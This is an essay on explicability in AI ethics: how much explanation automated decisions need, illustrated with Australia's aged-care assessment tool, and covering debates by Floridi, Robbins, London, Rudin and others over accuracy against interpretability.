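# Explicability in AI: how much explanation automated decisions need for public trust and accountability

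## What explicability means and whom it serves

Explicability, in the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI), is the demand that people be able to find out how an AI system works and who is accountable for it. It matters most where a system makes or shapes decisions about individuals, such as whether a bank lends to them, whether an employer interviews them, or how much care a government pays for. Writers on the subject disagree about how much explanation such decisions need, and about whether explanations earn public trust or make institutions accountable.

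Suppose an elderly woman in Australia asks the government for more help at home. A trained assessor enters details of her health, mobility and circumstances into a digital application, the Integrated Assessment Tool, and an algorithm assigns her a funding level. The level is lower than the assessor thinks right, but the assessor has no power to change it, and the government refuses the woman the extra hours. This procedure is real and dates from November 2025, as the aged-care news site HelloCare reported in *Coalition vows to give aged care assessors the power to overrule* (2026). The woman would ask how anyone reached this result and who answers for it.

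Neither question has a clear answer. On the first, HelloCare (2025) reported that the health department insists the tool is not AI but a rule-based process under the Aged Care Rules 2025, while critics and frontline workers call it a black box. On the second, the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026) show that an official, the assessment delegate, formally decides the woman's classification and must use the criteria and methods the rules prescribe. But Liao reported in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that the algorithm has the final say in practice, and that requests for review had risen nearly sixfold.

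A Senate inquiry heard that the decision to remove the assessors' override power was made in the run-up to the 2024–25 budget. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* takes its title from Senator David Pocock's question about what purpose the assessors then served. In October 2026 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, found that the department had administered the system unreasonably. The government expects to allow reviews in exceptional circumstances from January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). Until then, the law names a decision-maker, but the assessor who examined the woman's case cannot change the outcome.

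### The definition

Her two questions are, almost word for word, the two halves of the standard definition, which comes from AI4People, a European initiative whose scientific committee the philosopher Luciano Floridi chaired. In *AI4People*, Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2018) compared six sets of AI principles, 47 principles in all, including those of the Asilomar conference, a House of Lords committee and the engineers' association IEEE. Much of the material fitted under four headings from medical ethics, namely beneficence (do good), non-maleficence (do no harm), autonomy and justice. The recurring demand to understand how AI systems reach decisions, and to hold someone to account for them, did not fit. The committee named it explicability and divided it into intelligibility ("how does it work?") and accountability ("who is responsible for the way it works?").

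The committee added the principle because, it argued, the other four depend on it. People cannot tell whether a system does good or harm unless they understand what it is doing. They cannot sensibly choose to hand a decision over to it without some idea of how it would act in their place. Justice also requires them to know whom to hold responsible for a bad outcome, and for that they need some grasp of why it happened. Critics reply that something useful only for the sake of other principles is a means, not a principle. A year later, in *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society*, Floridi and Cowls (2019) kept the definition and added that intelligibility is for both non-experts, such as patients or business customers, and experts, such as product designers or engineers.

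The term entered European policy at about the same time. On 8 April 2019 the High-Level Expert Group on AI, an independent body that advised the European Commission and whose members included Floridi, published non-binding ethics guidelines. The group adopted explicability as one of four principles, alongside respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm and fairness. Ó Fathaigh (2019) summarised the guidelines in *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*.

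Below its four principles, the group set seven practical requirements, which separate the two parts of the definition. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) lists transparency, which includes explanations "adapted to the stakeholder concerned", as a separate requirement from accountability, which covers audits and redress. The group described the transparency requirement as "closely linked with the principle of explicability", in a passage that the EU-funded project PANELFIT quotes in *Transparency*. Readers of European documents therefore have to check whether "explicability" still includes the question "who answers for it?"

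### Neighbouring terms

Writers often use "transparency", "interpretability" and "explainability" to mean explicability, and even careful authors switch between such terms. In 2018 Floridi and colleagues recorded that a document by the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, one of their six sources, expressed the idea as "accountability", but in 2019 Floridi and Cowls listed the same document under "transparency".

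An operator is transparent when outsiders can see the data, the system and the business model behind it, though most readers may still not understand what they see. Interpretability is narrower and applies to the model itself. A model is interpretable if people can follow its own calculation, as they can with a short points score. Explainability is looser and covers any system for which someone can give an understandable account of an output, including an account that a separate method produces afterwards (a post-hoc explanation). These three terms concern what people can see or understand, while explicability also requires an identifiable person or body to answer for the decision, justify it, and bear consequences or put it right.

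The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for data science and AI, divides these ideas differently. It gives transparency two senses, one close to intelligibility and the other concerned with whether the operator can justify the system's design, use and results. The second sense is closer to accountability, but it doesn't specify who must answer for the system. That gap matters in the Australian case, because even if the government published every scoring rule, the assessor who examined the woman's case would still have no power to replace a result that looked wrong.

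### Why a system is opaque, and to whom

In the usual account, which follows Jenna Burrell's 2016 work, opacity has three sources. The first is secrecy, where a company or agency knows how its system works but does not disclose it. The second is lack of technical knowledge, where the information is available but the people who need it cannot understand it. The third is complexity, where a large machine-learning model computes its output from so many interacting numerical weights that its own engineers cannot trace how it was produced. Disclosure addresses secrecy, and help from someone who can explain the information can make up for missing knowledge, but neither does much about complexity. There, the choice is between a simpler model and a post-hoc explanation whose reliability is uncertain.

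A simple system can still be opaque to nearly everyone who uses it or is affected by it. If the Australian department describes its tool correctly, frontline workers call it a black box for reasons other than the complexity of machine learning.

Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, proposes that opacity is a relation between a system and a person. A bank may tell a customer only that "the system has decided" even though its staff could look up the reasons. Müller calls this shallow opacity and regards it as an exercise of power. In standard or "black box" opacity, the analysts do not know the reasons either. In deep opacity, they could not find them out even with their best efforts. Officials who say a system is too complicated to explain are claiming standard or deep opacity, but theirs may be a case of shallow opacity.

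An explanation can cover a whole system or a single decision. Explaining a system means saying what it takes into account, how it generally weighs these factors, how well it performs and where it fails. Explaining a decision means saying why this person got this result. Neither explanation includes the other. A model may perform equally well for every ethnic group while one applicant still has evidence that it discriminated against him, and it may harm a group as a whole without harming every member. The European expert group's main requirement was that people should be able to demand "a suitable explanation of the AI system's decision-making process", which could mean the process in general or in one case. In the same passage, which *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems* (2022) quotes, the group also wanted organisations to explain how far a system influences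 their decisions and why they deployed it.

### Who needs an explanation, and for what

The right explanation depends on who is asking. *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems* argues that an explanation built for one purpose generally does not suit another, and the history of explainable AI (XAI) supports this. According to *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023), designers first built explanation methods for data scientists who wanted to test and improve their models. Those methods then had to serve people with quite different questions.

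The decision subject, the person an automated decision is about, mostly asks why. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019), by the philosopher Carlos Zednik, contrasts this person with the operator, who enters inputs, receives outputs and mostly asks what the system is doing. A rejected applicant has more use for learning that a low income counted against the application than for an account of how the model represents income. Müller adds that someone who asks "why?" after a refusal wants reasons that could defend the output, not just its causes. It is doubtful that she gets them, since *Information That Matters* (2024) reports that current explanations rarely meet the needs of decision subjects or of the professionals who use these systems. The researchers in that study reversed the usual set-up by letting participants ask whatever they wanted to know about an algorithmic system and answering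 them aloud.

Officials who work with a system need something meaningful to tell the people affected by its results, which is why the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, includes them among the audiences for an explanation in *What goes into an explanation?*. They may also have to catch errors. *Meaningful XAI* distinguishes an official who validates every output before anyone acts on it from one who monitors the system and can stop it. Both need to recognise a bad output, but an explanation is of limited use to them if, like the Australian assessors, they cannot change the result. *Legally-Informed Explainable AI* (2025) argues that decision makers also need to understand their own legal liability if they are to protect other people from a system's mistakes.

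Auditors and courts usually become involved after a decision has been made. An auditor wants to know how the system performs over many cases, while a judge may need to know whether one particular output was lawful. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) notes that regulators and auditors may demand rigorous documentation as proof of compliance, whereas two plain sentences might satisfy an applicant. Floridi and colleagues recommended legal procedures for examining algorithmic decisions in court, with disclosure of commercially sensitive information where appropriate, and separate audits for unfair bias. A decision subject's lawyer has needs closer to those of auditors and courts than to the client's, because the lawyer has to build a case and the client may only want to understand what happened.

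Finally, the public has to judge whether an institution should use the system at all, and an explanation of a single result helps little with that. Asghari, Birner and colleagues (2022) would give a larger role to public and community advocates, who support people facing automated decisions and want to understand a model and its limitations as a whole. These advocates can spot patterns that no single applicant could see.

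### Justification, recourse and contestation

Audiences differ partly because they want to use what they learn for different purposes. Huang and Grote (2026) distinguish three such purposes in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*.

Huang and Grote use "justification" to mean grounds for using a system at all, on everyone to whom it will apply. The developers and the institution must show that the system is reliable, treats people fairly and measures what it should. One of their examples is a model that uses health costs as a stand-in for health needs. If costs do not capture needs well, the institution lacks a justification for using the model on anyone. An explanation of one patient's score would be unlikely to reveal this problem. Laypeople cannot run such checks themselves, so Huang and Grote think the public is entitled to an assurance that competent experts have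 done so.

Recourse is what a decision subject can change to get a better decision next time. A rejected job applicant who learns that one more internship would have led to an interview can look for an internship. Advice to be three years younger, even if accurate, would not help because applicants can't change their age. Offering recourse assumes that the decision was sound and that the applicant should change, which makes it a poor fit for some public services, such as the one that funds the Australian woman, who could probably raise her funding level by becoming more frail.

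Contestation is a decision subject's demand that the institution review or revoke a past decision. Huang and Grote imagine Kenji, a job applicant whom a model rejects. He would have got the job with one more year of experience, and he would also have got it if he were white. The fact about experience gives him recourse, while the fact about race gives him grounds to contest. To trigger a review, he only has to show a serious possibility of error, not prove the decision wrong. An employer that chooses which fact to tell him has an obvious incentive to choose the one about experience. A better choice of fact would not solve the problem, because recourse depends on features that people can change, and the features that make a decision contestable, such as race or age, are mostly ones that nobody can change at will.

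Huang and Grote confine their account to fully automated decisions. Cases where an official makes the final decision are harder, because the decision subject must also find out how the official weighed the system's recommendation. Many government decisions are, at least formally, of this kind.

Müller calls it "an open question" how far explicability should go. People accept weak reasons in everyday matters but insist on rigorous ones in court or where safety is at stake, and they are not especially good at explaining their own decisions. Floridi and colleagues treat explicability as a separate principle, equal in standing to doing good and avoiding harm. Others think tested accuracy matters more, so a system with a good record on the kind of cases it will meet deserves to be used even if nobody understands how it works. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, whose 2022 defence of a right to explanation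 Huang and Grote discuss, starts instead from the person the decision is about. Vredenburgh argues that institutions owe that person reasons, because without them people cannot navigate the rules that govern their lives or speak up for themselves when a decision goes wrong.

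## The case for and against a separate principle of explicability

Tom Beauchamp and James Childress set out the four principles of medical ethics in 1979. Almost forty years later, Floridi and colleagues added explicability as a fifth principle for AI. Critics object to making it a separate principle, or to applying it to AI in general, though few deny that some AI systems need explaining.

### Why four principles might not be enough

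In medicine, somebody usually understands the treatment and answers for it. A surgeon can explain why she recommends an operation, and the patient knows whom to complain about if it goes wrong. Bioethicists could therefore take this for granted in their four principles. Floridi and colleagues doubt that it holds for AI, because its workings are often unintelligible to all but the most expert observers and a small fraction of humanity designs it for nearly everyone else.

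A much-cited model for predicting deaths from pneumonia, which Rich Caruana and colleagues re-examined in 2015, learned from hospital records that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than others. This was true in the records only because doctors had sent those patients to intensive care, where aggressive treatment lowered their risk. A hospital that relied on the model to decide whom to admit might have sent its asthmatic patients home. Its doctors' commitment to doing good and avoiding harm would not have helped, because they could not see what the model had learned. Even if they had spotted the problem with asthma, they could not have known what similar mistakes the model contained.

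The argument from autonomy is less obvious. People who use AI willingly give up some of their power to decide, so their autonomy lies largely in choosing which decisions to hand over. Floridi and colleagues call this "meta-autonomy". They want people to keep that choice, to give up control only where something such as efficacy outweighs the loss, and to be able to take it back, as a pilot can switch off the autopilot. They therefore think the "decision about who should decide" has to draw on knowledge of how the AI would act. Suppose a bank must choose between a loan officer and a model. To understand what it would be agreeing to by choosing the model, the bank needs to know things it cannot learn from average accuracy, such as how the model treats applicants with irregular incomes and how many good customers it turns away to avoid a few bad ones.

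This argument requires only that the pilot know what the autopilot will do in bad weather and when it will fail, not how its software works, and extensive testing could supply much of that knowledge. The argument applies less well to people who never chose to delegate, such as the elderly woman in Australia, whose government made that choice for her. Floridi and colleagues acknowledge that the capacity to decide is unequal across society. The accountability half of explicability matters more for her, because she can ask someone to answer for the decision even though she cannot take it back from the algorithm.

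### Whether the four principles already cover it

Radiology is one of the medical specialties where AI is most advanced. In *Explicability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, Ursin, Timmermann and Steger (2021) examined why the profession wants its AI to be explicable. They found seven white papers that radiologists' and radiographers' associations had published between 2018 and 2020, all of which mentioned the opacity of AI systems as a reason. The French radiologists took the strictest position, that doctors must not use an algorithm's result, even as a second opinion, if they cannot explain it to the patient. None of the associations cited a five-principle framework. The only ethical codes they drew on were the Asilomar principles and, in one case, Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics.

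Ursin and colleagues then traced the reasons in these papers back to the existing principles. Doctors want to understand a result so that they can catch errors before anyone is hurt, which falls under non-maleficence and beneficence. Patients need explanations to give informed consent, which falls under autonomy. A patient denied treatment by the system can demand reasons as a matter of justice. Ursin and colleagues also accept that explicability can matter for its own sake. Patients may want to know that their doctors followed the right procedure whatever the outcome, or to understand an illness that nobody can treat. But autonomy and justice cover these wishes too. A fifth principle would therefore add nothing, and it would weaken the others and make it harder to work out how they interact, as every addition does. Medical lists have already grown long, with ten principles for global health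 nursing and sixteen for AI in nuclear medicine.

Seven documents from one specialty are weak evidence about AI in general. The white papers also refer to the four principles only implicitly, so Ursin and colleagues had to sort the reasons under them. More importantly, Ursin and colleagues define explicability more narrowly than Floridi and colleagues do, as the duty to make information understandable to patients, and mostly leave out the question of who is responsible. Radiology can leave that question out because its associations hold the radiologist responsible for the diagnosis whatever the software suggests. No one has a comparable responsibility in the Australian aged-care case.

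Other critics extend the objection beyond medicine. They hold that a principle is a general norm from which more specific duties derive, as many duties derive from "do no harm". Explicability, they argue, is a requirement that such norms sometimes impose, so it cannot be one of them. They also deny that explicability itself ever conflicts with beneficence. In their view, a hospital that hesitates over an accurate but opaque model is weighing the good the model could do against possible harm, unfairness or loss of autonomy, all of which the four principles already cover. Floridi had earlier taken a similar view of the related idea of transparency, writing with Matteo Turilli that it was a "pro-ethical condition" and not an ethical principle in itself.

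Defenders of the fifth principle answer that these critics demand too much of a principle. In the original version of the four-principle approach, a principle did not have to be the most general kind of norm. It belonged somewhere between moral theory and practical decisions, and it was included because people who disagreed about theory could agree on it. Defenders argue that explicability qualifies in the same way, because any plausible moral theory will accept that professionals must understand their tools to be held responsible for the results, and that it is reckless to use a tool they know they cannot understand. They also compare explicability to the "mutuality principle" that Joseph DeMarco suggested in 2005, which was likewise meant to help the other principles. It tells people to look for ways to make basic moral values support one another when they threaten to conflict. DeMarco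 thought it could not be derived from the other four principles because it is about them.

This reply is effective against the claim that a principle cannot be subordinate to other principles. It is less effective against Ursin and colleagues, who argue that a fifth principle is unnecessary and derived most of its content from the other four. DeMarco's principle has also only been proposed, not accepted as part of the list.

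In practice the two camps ask for much the same thing. Ursin and colleagues would keep opaque systems out of clinics unless they offer some degree of explicability. Herzog (2022), in *On the Ethical and Epistemological Utility of Explicable AI in Medicine*, defends explicability by arguing that it strengthens autonomy, beneficence and fairness, which critics of a separate principle could accept. A separate principle would mainly shift the burden of proof by requiring an institution to justify using an unexplained system. Otherwise, an objector must first show which harm, unfairness or loss of autonomy the missing explanation causes, which is hard to do when nobody understands the system. This shift seems a better reason for a fifth principle than any definition of the word "principle".

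### Robbins's case against a general rule

Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, rejects the demand for explicability, at least as a rule for AI. Robbins treats an explanation as an account of the considerations that led to a particular decision. Its purpose is to let the person using the system accept, disregard, challenge or overrule the result.

One of Robbins's arguments is that a principle of explicable AI is misdirected because it attaches the demand for an explanation to whatever makes the decision. Robbins holds that the need for an explanation depends on what a decision may do to people, not on the process that produced it. For example, a parent may reasonably ask a daughter why she hit her brother, but not insist on reasons when she suddenly starts to dance. Robbins argues that once the principle's supporters specify which decisions call for an explanation,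 their list will not be specific to AI, because it will apply equally to decisions made by people.

This argument is persuasive, and the Australian case supports it. The woman's claim to an explanation comes from what the refusal does to her, and it is equally strong whether or not the assessment tool counts as AI. Floridi and colleagues can accept most of the argument, because their recommendation covers only systems that make "socially significant decisions". Robbins grants that those who propose such principles do not mean to include all AI, but complains that their wording either includes all of it or leaves the limits unclear.

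There may still be a reason to single out machine learning. Doctors and officials often cannot say exactly how they reached a judgement, and psychologists have found that the reasons people give are not always the causes of what they did. Defenders of the fifth principle reply that an outsider can often still explain a human decision from the decision-maker's training and the norms of the profession. A machine-learning model learns from data and does not absorb norms in that way. If they are right, explaining the same decision requires more deliberate planning when a model makes it, even though the person affected is owed no more explanation than if a human had made it.

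Robbins also argues that a general rule requiring explanations would block useful and harmless systems. Many uses of machine learning carry little risk, in Robbins's view, and the rule would force developers to abandon these systems or replace them with weaker ones. One example is fraud detection, where a bank blocks a card until the customer confirms the payment. Another is software that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. The software recognised cardiac arrests an average of 30 seconds faster than human operators, and it was right 93% of the time, compared with 73% for the operators. Robbins concludes that people should judge such a system on its accuracy, not its reasons.

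That conclusion holds against a rule without exceptions, but some of Robbins's examples are less safe than they look. Robbins says that the emergency software cannot cause harm, since a caller whose cardiac arrest it misses is no worse off than without it, but concedes in a footnote that operators may come to assume that no alert means no cardiac arrest. Robbins also says that when software classifies a mole as malignant, the consequence is simply a biopsy. But a mole that the software wrongly classifies as harmless may never get a biopsy, and the software performed poorly on dark skin. Robbins fairly treats this as a failure of accuracy that an explanation would not have fixed, but it still shows that somebody has to investigate a system before calling it low-risk. Even critics who share Robbins's opposition to a fifth principle doubt that anyone can judge the risk without some understanding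 of how the system works.

### Whether explanations make machine learning redundant

Robbins's most ambitious argument takes its name from Joseph Heller's novel *Catch-22*, in which a pilot can escape combat duty only by making a request that proves him fit for it. The argument runs as follows:

1. If a decision requires an explanation, a person must be able to check that the considerations behind it are acceptable.
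2. Nobody can make that check without already knowing which considerations are acceptable.
3. Anyone who knows which considerations are acceptable can write them into a conventional program.
4. A conventional program follows explicit rules, so its owners can explain its decisions without machine learning.

Robbins argues that machine learning is redundant wherever a decision requires an explanation. He imagines a lender whose model refuses an applicant for being short and living in a neighbourhood where most people have dark skin. A loan officer would reject that explanation, but would accept a low ratio of debt to savings and a high ratio of income to rent as grounds for a loan. An officer who already knows that these ratios justify a loan could have put them into an ordinary program from the start.

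The third premise is the weak one, for a reason that does not come from a published reply to Robbins. Knowing which considerations are relevant is different from knowing how to weigh them. Suppose a bank is sure that exactly ten yes-or-no facts about an applicant matter, such as whether she has a steady job and whether she has missed a payment. These facts can combine in 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, ways. The bank cannot tell from the list alone which combinations deserve a loan, or whether a steady job makes up for a missed payment. It can use machine learning to learn that from the records of past loans. An explanation is still useful to a loan officer who could never have written the rules, because it can show that a refusal rested on missed payments and not on the applicant's address.

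Although written for another purpose, *When is Explainable AI Useful?* (Robbins, 2025) gives further reasons to doubt the premise. Hiring committees can reasonably disagree about how much each consideration should count, and machine learning is valuable because it detects patterns that people cannot put into words. An early success was reading handwritten numbers, a task nobody could code by hand because nobody could state the rules.

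The second premise is also open to doubt, though this objection, too, does not come from a published reply. People can recognise an unacceptable consideration without having a list of acceptable ones. Hardly anyone writing rules for pneumonia would include "do not treat asthma as a protection", yet a doctor who saw the model doing so would object at once. Similarly, an applicant who learns that the bank refused her because of an unpaid debt can reply that she has no such debt, even if she doesn't know what lenders may properly take into account.

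Robbins can give two good answers. The first, from the 2025 paper, is that a model that never receives race as an input can reconstruct it from an address, a name or a combination of features that nobody would recognise as a stand-in for race. A check for forbidden considerations could then pass a model that in effect uses one. The second is that a bank that lacks only the weights can learn them with an interpretable model, so it doesn't need an opaque one. Robbins ends the 2025 paper by advising people to avoid black-box models wherever interpretability is a requirement. The argument therefore survives in a reduced form. It doesn't show that machine learning is redundant, but it challenges the use of opaque models for decisions that call for reasons. That challenge is weaker if an interpretable model would be less accurate, as Robbins assumed in 2019.

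### A duty that varies with the stakes

Cheon (2025), in *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics*, keeps the principle but weakens it to a prima facie duty, one that holds unless a weightier duty overrides it. The duty applies when an algorithm directly assesses people's abilities or character in ways that affect their lives, as in sentencing or hiring, but not when a program plays Go. It falls on developers, on the organisations that adopt their systems and on regulators. A hospital may override it to use a diagnostic model that is more accurate than any explicable one, and an emergency service may do so when there is no time to produce explanations. An employer may have to limit what it discloses to protect an applicant's privacy. Cheon adds that such trade-offs are legitimate only if the people affected accept them, which is a demanding condition for a public service that its users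 cannot leave.

Cheon also disagrees with Robbins about the purpose of explanations. Robbins would give them to the bank officer rather than the applicant, because an applicant who hears that her debts are too high for her income cannot tell whether that justified a refusal. Cheon replies that an explanation may be necessary for that judgement even if it is not sufficient, and that explanations should support warranted trust as well as the officer's control. Warranted trust is trust by the decision subject that the system and the people behind it deserve. Cheon does not think this trust always requires an explanation. People can reasonably rely on a pill whose mechanism is unknown if trials have shown that it is safe and effective and they know when to take it.

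*Justifiability and AI* (2026) argues that a justifiable model can be trusted even if nobody can explain it. The paper separates motivating reasons, which led to a decision, from normative reasons, which count in favour of it, and holds that justification needs only the normative ones. Robbins took the opposite view in 2019, arguing that if an algorithm labels someone dangerous because of race, a judge should reject the label even if it is correct. Robbins is more convincing where a decision passes judgement on a person, since people have a complaint against a court that reaches the right verdict for a racist reason. A patient has much less to complain about if an algorithm finds her tumour on a scan in a way nobody can explain and a biopsy confirms it.

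The remaining duty to explain a decision grows with its stakes, and two features of the decision matter most. The first is how much damage a mistake does and how easily people can undo it. A customer can unblock a bank card with a phone call, while months without enough care may do lasting harm to a frail woman. The second is whether anyone can check the result independently, a distinction that Robbins develops in the 2025 paper. A biopsy can show that a mole is harmless, but no test can show that an employer chose the best candidate, or that many decisions about a person's support were right. The case for requiring an explanation is strongest when a mistake would be serious and no such check exists, because people can then examine only the reasons for the decision.

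Other duties can override the demand for intelligibility, but they should not weaken the demand for accountability in the same way. A hospital may have good grounds for using a model it cannot explain, but it still chose the model, and its patients need someone to answer for that choice all the more because they cannot inspect the reasons. Institutions also have an interest in calling their own decisions low-stakes. Floridi and colleagues recommend that the public help decide which tasks to keep away from AI, and the public would also be well placed to say which decisions need explaining.

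## Accuracy against explainability

Suppose a health service wants software to screen 10,000 people for a disease that 200 of them have. It can choose an opaque model that detects 90% of the people who are ill or an interpretable one that detects 85%. The opaque model misses 20 people and the interpretable one misses 30, so insisting on a model that its doctors can follow leaves ten more people with an undetected illness.

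Some philosophers of medicine think the choice is as easy as this comparison makes it look. Their opponents answer that ten extra detections may not lead to ten extra patients being treated, or that the accuracy gap between such models is usually smaller than people assume. This dispute also affects Robbins's challenge to opaque models, which is much weaker if avoiding them means more patients die.

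### The case for tested performance

Alex John London made the best-known case for opaque models in 2019. London argues that doctors have never insisted on knowing how a treatment works. They treated pain with aspirin for most of a century before anyone understood its mechanism, and they still do not know for certain why lithium steadies people's moods. In *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023) repeat both examples but argue against London's conclusion.

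Confident explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. It took a series of clinical trials to show that the theory was false. London therefore wants regulators to treat a medical AI system much as they treat a drug. They would approve it only for tasks on which developers had tested it, require trials against standard care, and keep checking it afterwards. Choosing a less accurate model puts patients at risk, and London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless there is firm reason to expect other benefits that make up for this risk.

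London denies that the pneumonia model, an apparent counterexample, was wrong to treat asthma as protective, because it correctly predicted what would happen to patients under the usual care. The mistake would have been to use it to decide who needed care, which nobody had tested it to do. This reply is fair, but it relies on someone noticing that the two tasks differ, and doctors are more likely to notice if they can see what the model has learned about asthma.

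Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, support the same position with a theory of knowledge they call computational reliabilism. Under this theory, a doctor may believe an algorithm's result if the process behind it yields trustworthy results most of the time. In their example of a system that calculates chemotherapy doses, the doctor does not have to follow the calculation, but she needs evidence that the system is reliable. Its developers should have compared its results with known solutions and experimental data, and checked that the results are not an accident of how they built the model. The past success of similar methods and endorsement by experts also count as evidence.

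Durán and Jongsma argue that transparency cannot replace this evidence. If a second program explains the first, the doctor needs a reason to believe the second program too. This is a problem for post-hoc explanations, but not for a short points score, which doctors can read without another program. Durán and Jongsma also waver on whether reliability requires transparency. They first say it does not, but later add transparency to their list of evidence and call it necessary.

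A doctor with a reliable result still has to decide what to do. Durán and Jongsma describe an algorithm that predicts a life-threatening infection in a premature baby. To be safe, one doctor gives antibiotics at once, while another waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both believe the prediction but disagree about which risk to take. Durán and Jongsma conclude that reliability is necessary but not sufficient for acting on a result, and that doctors can be responsible for using an algorithm they don't fully understand, as they already are for MRI scanners.

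### Whether machines face a double standard

Human judgement is also opaque, which gives defenders of opaque AI another argument. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, suspect that people demand more of machines because they overestimate how well humans can explain themselves. A loan officer may favour a well-dressed applicant within seconds and find reasons afterwards. A judge can say how much weight she gave each factor in a sentence, but not what went on in her mind when she assigned the weights. Appeal courts could in theory correct for this, but they rarely overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness was telling the truth. Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, reports that the psychologist Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues similarly think people worry more about algorithms because they wrongly believe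 they understand how other humans decide.

Zerilli and colleagues want the standard of transparency to depend on a decision's stakes, not on whether a person or a machine makes it. For high-stakes decisions such as parole or medical screening, they would require both certification and regular performance reviews. They want explanations to give practical reasons, such as which factors counted and how much. They take this idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished explaining behaviour by a thing's design from explaining it by beliefs and desires. For example, if Mary stays at home on a Saturday night, her friends want to hear that she is saving for a house, not what her neurons were doing.

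Zerilli and colleagues direct their main criticism at a House of Lords committee that reported on AI in 2018. The committee wanted regulators to be able to insist on more transparent AI in fields such as law, medicine and finance, even if that made it somewhat less accurate. Zerilli and colleagues object that this would hold machines to a standard that judges and doctors do not meet, in the fields that would benefit most from better decisions.

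The argument also needs the premise that if opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision makers, nobody should worry that it isn't transparent enough. Hill sets out and disputes this premise in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, and it does look weak. A hospital that cannot make its surgeons more transparent may still be able to buy more transparent software, and it is hard to see why the limits on its surgeons' transparency should excuse opaque software.

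Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021) develop this objection in *Algorithmic and human decision making*. They argue that engineers can inspect and redesign an algorithm but not a human brain, so people bear more responsibility for what their algorithms decide than for what other people decide. Their example is the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, which killed 189 people. A faulty sensor sent the wrong angle to the aircraft's stability software, which relied heavily on that one sensor and pushed the nose down. Saying that the software "believed" the plane was going up would be the kind of explanation Zerilli and colleagues recommend, but it would not help anyone prevent another crash. For that, investigators had to know how the engineers had designed the system.

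Günther and Kasirzadeh also doubt that every algorithm's decisions can be explained by practical reasons. A neural network that recognises dogs in photographs may rely on some product of pixel colours that matches no human concept. Its developers could describe that quantity only approximately in everyday words, and could not check whether the description was faithful.

The crash shows that investigators and auditors need details of a system's design, which is a narrower conclusion than a general double standard. Zerilli and colleagues could accept it without requiring that every loan applicant receive those details. The crash also involved a fault that people could find by reading the design, whereas an investigator might have every detail of a large neural network and still not know why it failed. That is a reason to think carefully before choosing one, whether or not machines are compared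 with people.

### From accurate results to healthier patients

London assumes that patients benefit when a model is more accurate. Hatherley and colleagues reply that a correct result does a patient no good until a doctor acts on it. Research on "algorithm aversion" has found that experts often reject an algorithm's advice even when following it would produce better results, especially if they find the algorithm opaque or have seen it make a mistake.

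In the screening example, suppose doctors follow up 90% of the interpretable model's correct alerts but only 80% of the opaque model's. They would then treat 153 of the ill people using the interpretable model and 144 using the opaque one. The opaque model loses its whole advantage once doctors follow up its alerts about 6% less often than the other model's.

Some doctors do not want the most accurate model. Hatherley and colleagues cite interviews in which some pathologists thought an AI system should be as accurate as possible, while others only wanted it to point out suspicious areas of an image for them to judge. For the second group, knowing why the system picked out an area might be worth more than a few points of accuracy.

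Hatherley and colleagues have good reason to separate accuracy from benefit, but they do not show that patients do better with interpretable models. They note little evidence that even very accurate medical AI improves patients' health, but the same is true of the simpler models they prefer. If doctors ignore good advice from a model, a hospital might also do better to train the doctors than to change the software. Hatherley and colleagues reply that developers have to take doctors' preference for interpretable models into account as long as it is widespread, even if it is only a prejudice.

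The two sides are closer than their language suggests. London opposes a blanket preference for simple models, and Hatherley and colleagues oppose a blanket preference for accurate ones. London also wants trials to measure what happens to patients, which would include the effects of every alert that a doctor ignored. The health service would learn more from running such a trial with both of its models than from either argument.

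### Whether the trade-off exists

Everyone cited so far has assumed that the opaque model is more accurate. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability must conflict. To show how the myth spreads, Rudin reproduces a chart from DARPA, the American military research agency, that shows more accurate methods as less explainable. The chart is not based on data, and its axes have no units.

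Rudin's claim is strongest for tabular records, where each row is a person and each column means something, such as age or number of previous arrests. Once analysts have prepared such data carefully, simple models often predict about as well as complex ones. Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, and the company that owns it keeps the formula secret. A machine-learning algorithm called CORELS produced a much shorter model, which predicts an arrest within two years if any of these conditions holds:

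- the person is a man aged 18 to 20
- the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences
- the person has more than three prior offences

For everyone else, the model predicts no arrest. On data from Broward County, Florida, its three rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, which makes it harder to believe Durán and Jongsma's description of COMPAS as highly accurate.

Short models also give officials fewer chances to make clerical mistakes, which Rudin says have sometimes decided whether a defendant got bail. If officials enter each item wrongly 1% of the time, they will make a mistake on about 73% of forms with 130 items and about 3% of forms with three. A judge can also see what a short model leaves out. COMPAS leaves out how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects many judges do not know this. A judge who does know still cannot tell how far to adjust the score, because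 she cannot see how COMPAS calculated it.

COMPAS is nevertheless a poor test of whether complexity improves accuracy. Experts designed it without standard machine learning, and Rudin concedes that it would probably be interpretable if its owner published it. The comparison shows that courts gained no accuracy by accepting a secret formula. Rudin has better evidence from other studies, which found that standard and interpretable machine-learning methods predict reoffending about equally well across many types of crime.

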